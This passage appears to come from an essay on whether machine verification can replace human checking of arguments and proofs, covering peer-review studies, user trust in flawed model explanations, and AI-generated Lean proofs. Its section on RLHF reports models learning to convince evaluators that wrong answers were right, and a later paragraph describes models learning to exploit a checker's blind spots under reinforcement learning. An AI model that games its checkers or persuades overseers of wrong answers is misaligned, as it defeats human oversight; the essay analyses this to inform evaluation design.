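The experiment also tested trust in the author by withholding the authors' names from some reviewers. This had no effect on how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who weren't given the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0), whereas deference to known names would be expected to make them more likely to recommend it. But this was one paper by one group of authors, and reviewers in trials of that period often worked out who the authors were.

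Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each one. On average, reviewers found 2.58 to about 3 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

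The number of errors found also varied widely between reviewers, with a mean of 2.58 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had noticed each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers evidently found several errors while others found almost none. If reviewers find 29% of the errors on average, two chosen at random can be expected to miss at least half of them between them, and more if some errors are hard for everyone.

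Training doesn't seem to make reviewers much better at detecting errors. Schroter and colleagues assigned reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten such studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

These rates may understate what referees notice, because a referee's job is to advise an editor, and someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. The best automatic checkers found 60% to 81% of the errors planted in more recent papers, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the papers, errors and instructions were different. Models, at least, find more errors when told to look for them than when asked for an ordinary review.

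Competent readers of a long technical document miss most of its errors, and I would expect the same of people reading a trace, but I would not carry over the 30% figure. The planted errors were weaknesses in medical papers, which readers often detect by knowing how such studies should work, and an invalid step in a trace is a different kind of mistake. A trace may also be much shorter than a paper, which should make errors easier to find, but its prose may contain fewer hints about where to slow down.

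### Trust that follows the answer

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary users on explanations written by a model. For 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short description, they had GPT-4V reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. People and a second model checked that these "clean" explanations had none of three flaws: a missing important step, a contradiction between steps, or a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. The researchers then inserted one of these flaws into some of the explanations.

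Each of 800 online workers in the United States saw one explanation. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Half the verdicts matched the answer in the source collection, which reflects a consensus of annotators ("right" in the table), and half contradicted it ("wrong").

| Explanation | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
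|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Across both kinds of verdict, people reported an error in 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean explanations.

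Participants' trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. Even the least trusted kind of flawed explanation for a right verdict scored 3.02, compared with 1.97 for a clean explanation of a wrong one. Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error. This is partly reasonable, because participants were asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, and a right verdict is some evidence that it can. But it makes a user's trust a poor guide to whether the argument was good.

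People were also more likely to report errors when the verdict was wrong. Reports rose by 17 to 27 percentage points, including a 23-point rise for clean explanations. For contradictions, the gap in reports between flawed and clean explanations was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one, so a wrong verdict hardly helped people tell whether an explanation was flawed.

A sound argument can't have a false conclusion. So if the source collection's verdict is true, a "clean" explanation for the opposite verdict must have a false premise or an invalid step, even if it has none of the three flaws. Some of the 27% who reported an error may have found that premise or step.

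### What happens when people miss the error

Participants who noticed the flaw in an explanation rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average. Those who missed it rated their trust at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for explanations without flaws. Park and colleagues conclude that people who miss an error rely on the system as though the explanation had none.

That comparison understates the difference between the two groups, because people missed more errors when the verdict was right, and they trusted right verdicts more in general. If the conditions were equally large, about 64% of the missed errors came with a right verdict, compared with half of the clean explanations. Clean explanations with the same 64% share of right verdicts would have had an average trust of about 3.6. By this rough adjustment, trust was about 0.4 points lower when people missed a flaw and about a full point lower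 when they noticed one. The conclusion still holds, but less strongly. Whether people noticed a flaw was also not randomized, so those who were already suspicious may have looked harder.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. The researchers reworded explanations with phrases such as "might" and "possibly", or "clearly" and "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Still, the effect was largest for missing steps, and a model can easily produce confident wording. Gani and colleagues' results suggest that how hesitant a trace sounds can be mostly a matter of style.

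Missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect, but they are also the most debatable. People leave out obvious steps in nearly every ordinary argument, which is why Feng and colleagues' solver passed hardly any traces until a model supplied the unstated premises. A participant who didn't object to a missing step may have filled it in correctly. (The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people missed an omission but still reported high agreement or trust. The main text has 27.5%, while an appendix has 42% for right verdicts and 35% for wrong ones.)

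The participants were not experts, and half of them took less than seven minutes. Moral judgements also make it easy for people to start from the conclusion. A mathematician reading a proof would probably do better, but one who already believes the theorem faces a similar temptation.

### Models looking for the same flaws

Park and colleagues also gave the explanations to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked them to find the flaws.

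| Flaw | People who reported an error | Models' detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30% to 68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70% to 94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50% to 88% |

The models did about as well as people or better, and they had the most trouble with the same flaw. Checking again didn't help much with missing steps. In a smaller test with five attempts per explanation, a single attempt caught 28.4% of the missing steps. If the attempts had been independent, five would have caught about 81% at least once, but they caught 42.0%.

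Defining the flaws made a much larger difference. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judging model detected 31% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean explanations. With definitions of the three flaws, it detected 79% without flagging more of the clean explanations. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the clean explanations. The human participants were asked only the general question, so the study doesn't show how much the same definitions would have helped them.

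### Training a model to win approval

Human judgement becomes a weaker check if developers train a model to satisfy it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied this in question answering and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models learned to exploit weaknesses in how people evaluate answers and to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

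The researchers also tried rewarding only correctness, meaning the right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, nothing rewarded the model for explaining itself better, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Evaluators can therefore withhold approval from correct answers that are poorly explained, as well as approve the persuasive wrong answers produced under the other reward.

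The experiment used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how persuasive current models are when they are wrong. As with probes and gradually rising confidence, the underlying problem is that training a model on a signal can make the signal less informative. Outcome supervision avoids rewarding persuasion directly, but it doesn't give people clearer reasoning to check.

### Experts whose own answers were wrong

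Experts can also make mistakes in the answers that researchers use to grade a model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists, most of which a leading expert could solve in about a day or less. The answers were numbers that would be very hard to guess. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

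The specialists had an advantage over a referee because they had worked out the solutions themselves, often by adapting their own published calculations. They still missed errors that came to light only when the model reached a different number. The model had solved the problems independently rather than reviewing the specialists' solutions, and the mismatch showed where to look for errors.

A mismatch with the experts' answer helps find expert errors only if the second solver is accurate. Suppose the experts are wrong on 6% of problems (an invented figure), their errors are independent of the model's, and two wrong answers never match. Astra was wrong on 2% of the problems, so about three quarters of its mismatches with the experts would involve an expert error. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, so about a tenth of its mismatches would involve one.

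The errors the paper describes came to light when an expert and Astra disagreed, so this procedure would miss a mistake they both made. The specialists also knew Astra's answer when they corrected their own, which could have influenced them, although that is less of a concern when the answer is a number that can be checked by calculation. The result shows that Astra is better at these calculations than the first grading suggested, but it doesn't show that Astra's written reasoning was sound, because Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers.

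### Judgements with no answer to check

Researchers can't settle which of two research ideas is better by redoing a calculation, as physicists can with a disputed number. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested whether models could predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59% to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. That rise could be due to chance, since each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, and agreement across all confidence levels didn't improve.

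Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. The most common reason, in 23% of cases, was that they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. But in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, so more time would probably have prevented some of these mistakes.

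The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident in their preference and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

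People probably did better than the models here. The gap of 17 percentage points is large, even though each model's margin of error is about ten points and the human estimate is uncertain too. But the 77% applies only to the clearest cases, and it measures agreement with other researchers from the same small group, not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, so a model with good but unusual judgement would score badly.

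The task caused some of the models' trouble. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the preferences when the two proposals answered different questions.

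## Whether machine verification can stand in for human checking

Referees miss most planted errors, and ordinary users trust a bad argument more when they agree with its conclusion, which is a reason to hand the checking to machines. But careful reading has traditionally served four purposes, and a machine may serve one of them but not another.

Charlie's claim to a benefit, which a solver checked in an earlier example, involves all of these purposes. One is to certify that the steps follow, for example that a birth year of 2005 puts Charlie under 21 in 2023. Another is to confirm that the argument proves the right claim, that Charlie qualifies in 2023 rather than another year. Someone also has to judge whether the premises, including the birth year, are true. And an official who will decide the next case needs to understand why Charlie qualifies, because the next child may be in a different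 situation, such as living with a grandparent.

### The argument for substitution

The case for machine checking starts from the fact that no researcher can personally verify every result they use, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck." In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that a formal verifier check the proof and people check only the statement. For example, the proof of Fermat's last theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem fits on one line, so checking its translation into formal language is much easier than checking the proof.

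Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The machine is at least as reliable as a person at judging whether the steps follow.
2. The formal statement, with its definitions, is short enough for a person to check.
3. Any premises about the world are true, and someone has established this separately.
4. Nobody needs anything from the check except to know that the conclusion is true.

Miranda defends the first two premises and accepts that people must still understand the question, the definitions and the assumptions. The premise about the world matters a great deal in medicine but hardly at all in pure mathematics. Mathematicians disagree most about the last premise.

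### What a pass is worth

A checker's error rates don't directly give the chance that an argument it passes is sound. Suppose 20% of arguments are sound, and the checker passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, it passes 18 sound ones and 8 unsound ones:

P(sound | passed) = 18 ÷ (18 + 8) = 69%

The verifier classifies 90% of all arguments correctly, but nearly a third of the arguments it passes are unsound. If half the arguments had been sound, only 10% of those it passed would have been unsound.

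A debate in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive concerned a proposal to require formal verification of AI-generated mathematics. One participant worried that this would be a double standard, since nobody requires it of other mathematics, but then began to reconsider. One reason to treat AI-generated mathematics differently is that a referee's approval is weaker evidence of soundness when more of the submissions are unsound. This reason depends on the quality of the submissions, so it would apply to large numbers of unchecked proofs from any source, and much less to a few results that a laboratory had already examined closely.

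A model can also easily try again. If a checker accepts 5% of unsound attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent unsound attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance down to 5%, the checker would have to accept no more than about 0.26% of unsound attempts.

Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 problems, always writing sound arguments for those and unsound ones for the other 80. It submits attempts at each problem until one passes or it reaches a limit. The checker still passes 90% of sound arguments. The table shows what share of accepted arguments is sound.

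| Attempts allowed per problem | 10% false acceptance | 1% false acceptance | 0.1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | 22% | 58% | 93% |

Retrying can add only two sound arguments, because 18 of the 20 pass the first time. But it also gives the model up to 19 more attempts at each of the other 80 problems, and each attempt may contain an error that the checker misses. At a 10% false acceptance rate, the checker eventually accepts an unsound argument for about 70 of those 80. The decline therefore comes from the problems that the model can't solve. If every attempt at every problem had the same 20% chance of being sound, the first one to pass would be sound 69% of the time, however many had failed before it.

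Real attempts aren't independent. If all 20 contain the same error, and the checker either always catches that error or always misses it, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 5%. But selection can also raise the false acceptance rate more than the table shows, because the author may learn what the checker accepts. A checker whose only weakness is that it doesn't detect missing steps might pass 5% of unsound arguments from authors who don't know this, and nearly all of them from an author who has learned to leave out whatever it can't justify. Reinforcement learning against a checker rewards a model for finding such weaknesses, so a false acceptance rate measured before training may be much too low afterwards.

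One remedy is to add a new checker that played no part in the selection. If it had the same 90% and 10% rates, and its misses were independent of the first checker's, it would pass 18 sound and 7 unsound arguments from those accepted after 20 attempts. The share of sound arguments would rise back from 22% to 72%. Reporting how many attempts came before the one that passed also helps, since a reader who sees only the successful attempt can't make this calculation.

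Proof assistants are valuable here because their false acceptance rate for honest attempts is probably far below any in the table. De Moura explains that the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture needed two unrelated bugs to get past two kernels. A model that tries millions of times could still find such bugs, which is a good reason to check AI-written proofs with several up-to-date kernels.

### Who checked what in 2026

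In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in discrete geometry. At first there was no Lean version, so anyone who wanted to check the result had to read the paper, according to Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Lean's library Mathlib.

Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had machine-translated the paper into Lean. Buzzard and a postdoctoral researcher, Thomas Browning, examined the code and saw that it proved that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. The known proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages. The Lean code therefore verified the new part of the argument and relied on the published literature for the old part, which is reasonable as long as someone notices that the theorem was assumed.

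A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The company's Sol model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib had gained in nine years. Lean is also a programming language, and a malicious file could damage the computer, so Buzzard ran the code in isolation. He found that it did prove hard theorems in number theory.

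A smaller case from July comes closest to what Miranda recommends. A correspondent sent Buzzard 12 pages in which Sol gave a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read them and asked for a Lean version, which another model produced in four hours. After scanning the 1,076 lines for dangerous commands, he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled and that the statement used only Mathlib concepts and expressed the intended claim. He then knew the counterexample was right without having read the argument for it.

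The Riemann hypothesis was a much larger test. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

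Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
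- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
- **Could it exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean's official kernel and several independently written ones accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with the help of Claude Code. The log he published on the first day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that people still had to judge some questions themselves. All 175,187 modules compiled, and two independent kernels accepted the whole proof, one of them in just over three minutes. But two older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition, and another ran out of steps on five modules until its limit was raised. Someone had to establish that these were limitations of the checkers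 rather than faults in the proof. According to the log, the "generalized" hypothesis in the release also covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which a reader of the headlines might not have realized.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Masullo considered the draft far from ready, so this was not a major failure of human reading. The models gave mathematicians a list of problems to investigate, whereas Lean's check determined whether each step was valid.

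In December, a Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The answer is no, and the counterexample takes five pages. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the company released it with a Lean proof.

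Go Check Yourself, an outside auditor, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three kernels (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The auditors also unfolded the definitions to check that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, a broader class with known counterexamples. A valid proof of the Banach-space statement would also have compiled, but it would have added nothing new.

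Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported on December 3, the day after Anthropic's release, that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now up to the scientific community. I think the machine check should carry more weight than the community's judgment on whether the theorem is true, because three kernels are more reliable than a referee who reads five pages. Readers can still check whether the construction is useful elsewhere and whether the paper gives the same argument as the code, which Bastounis and colleagues showed a passing Lean check doesn't guarantee.

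### How much there is to check in a statement

People had little to read in the Riemann case because Mathlib already contained the definitions. The same was true of Fermat's last theorem, which Claude agents formalized in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Xena gives a version in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

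Other famous statements are much longer once the definitions are included. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines that weren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

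Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave that group off the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the statement easier to prove, such as a condition that excludes some groups from the theorem, so someone still has to read the definitions to check for them.

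The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard estimates that about 38 have code that doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's, but "it comes with Lean code" is an easy phrase to misread. (OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.)

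Having people check only a theorem's statement, while a machine checks the proof, works best for old questions posed in well-established terms. It saves less effort for a new theory, because people must also check the new definitions, and choosing those well may be most of the work.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result in other work, rather than by deriving it formally. Errors tend to surface along the way. They concluded that formal proofs of computer programs could not earn the same kind of trust, because these proofs are so long and tedious that nobody would do any of this with them.

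Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, called the essay "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". In a more detailed reply, *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that a community's acceptance doesn't make a proof valid, since a community can accept a bad proof and ignore a good one. Fetzer was just as doubtful about program verification as the essay was, but because a proof can only be about an abstract model of a program, and the physical machine that runs the program may not behave like the model.

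The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the 1979 essay's account of where certainty comes from. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, when nobody could have read its 17 million lines. But that confidence also had social sources. People had used and corrected Mathlib's definitions for many years, different programmers had written the kernels, and dozens of volunteers repeated the compilation. The discussion and reuse that De Millo and colleagues described still took place, but around the tools and the theorem's statement instead of the proof.

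*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) is more convincing as an account of what else mathematicians get from a proof. It distinguishes a *logical* proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both, so intelligibility alone isn't enough. In the 1990s, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that one of William Thurston's great insights had come with incomplete proofs and could hold back a field instead of inspiring it.

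Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. A result on the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because it had a readable proof as well as Lean code. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations came second; its general strategy was clear, but its paper needed more work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three had Lean proofs, so results with the same kind of machine verification can still differ in how well mathematicians understand them.

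An undigested solution might even do harm. Tao (2026), in a post from September, before these results, used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well, and a solution wouldn't radically change their methods. Much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while solving it, and a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further progress. The worry is plausible, but it is a prediction about how mathematicians will respond, and they have had only weeks to do so for most of these results.

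*This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that whoever proves a theorem should at least explain what they did, including which steps are new and which are well known. By that standard, a Lean file with no explanation is unfinished work even if it is correct. Alpöge did not try to meet the standard. He first joked that a written version of the proof would take more than 250,000 pages, then estimated about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In the announcement, he says he expects others to simplify the argument massively (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

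Others care more about certainty. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales writes that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. Hales had reason to value a formal check, because his proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres was hard for people to verify. Formalizing it took about 20 years of human labour. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, by contrast, doubts that formalization adds anything besides certainty. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks whether anyone would be satisfied by a verified proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand.

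Formalization can add more than Fortnow allows. A reader replied with an example from a talk by Tao, whose team had formalized a recent proof. When someone suggested an improvement to a small early step, the team could immediately derive a better constant in the final result. De Millo and colleagues thought formal proofs couldn't support this kind of reuse. However, the proof's authors already understood it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalization of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians had understood for decades.

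Checking also trains the people who do it. Sidharth Hariharan and colleagues were formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the start-up Math, Inc. unexpectedly finished the formalization with AI. They told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that they had planned to use part of the project for a student's undergraduate thesis. The theorem is equally certain either way, but a field that stops giving such work to students may later have fewer people who can tell whether 5,600 lines of definitions are right.

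I find the case for replacing human checking with machine verification convincing when the goal is to certify a proof's steps, but not when the goal is to understand the proof. The two goals don't conflict much, since someone trying to understand a certified proof at least knows they won't find a fatal gap in it.

### Where no formal oracle exists

Miranda suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically, leaving people mainly to ask the right question. But writing a diagnosis as a formula doesn't let a solver confirm it, just as the solver couldn't confirm Charlie's birth year. Fetzer's objection to program verification is stronger here, because the gap between a model and the world is usually much wider in medicine, law or policy than in a computer.

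Suppose a model recommends 400 mg of a drug because the patient weighs 80 kg and the dose is 5 mg per kilogram. A calculator can be used to check the multiplication, but not whether the weight is up to date, whether the patient's kidneys can clear the drug, or whether this is the right drug. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but not that the case supports the argument. A policy forecast may follow logically from its assumptions about how people will respond to a tax, but its critics will dispute those assumptions. Checking the steps by machine is still worthwhile in all three fields because it takes little effort and lets people concentrate on the premises.

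For everything else, the available machine checkers are models that read and judge, so the arithmetic of imperfect checkers applies in full. A lawyer who requests new drafts until a second model approves one is selecting for acceptance, like the model with 20 attempts. False acceptance rates are also harder to measure here, because that requires cases where someone knows which arguments were unsound. Doctors can get some of these cases by following patients, though a patient may recover after a bad decision. Courts overturn some rulings, but another court may disagree about the same question. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given policy.

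Rough figures are still enough to decide when a person should look again. Leaving aside sound arguments that the person might wrongly reject, a human check is worth its cost if

P(unsound | passed) × share of errors the person catches × cost of acting on an error > cost of the check

If we use the 69% from earlier and assume that a person catches half the errors, the first two terms multiply to about 15%. The check is then worthwhile if acting on an error would cost more than about 6.5 times as much as the check, which must be true of most medical and legal decisions that matter. If the false acceptance rate is 0.1% and there is only one attempt, an error would have to cost about 450 times as much as the check.

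People affected by a decision also need reasons they can use. A patient deciding whether to accept a treatment has to weigh its risks against their own priorities, and someone appealing a benefit refusal has to know which premise to dispute. If the benefits office had recorded the wrong birth year for them, a notice saying only that a machine had verified the decision would give them no way to find the mistake.
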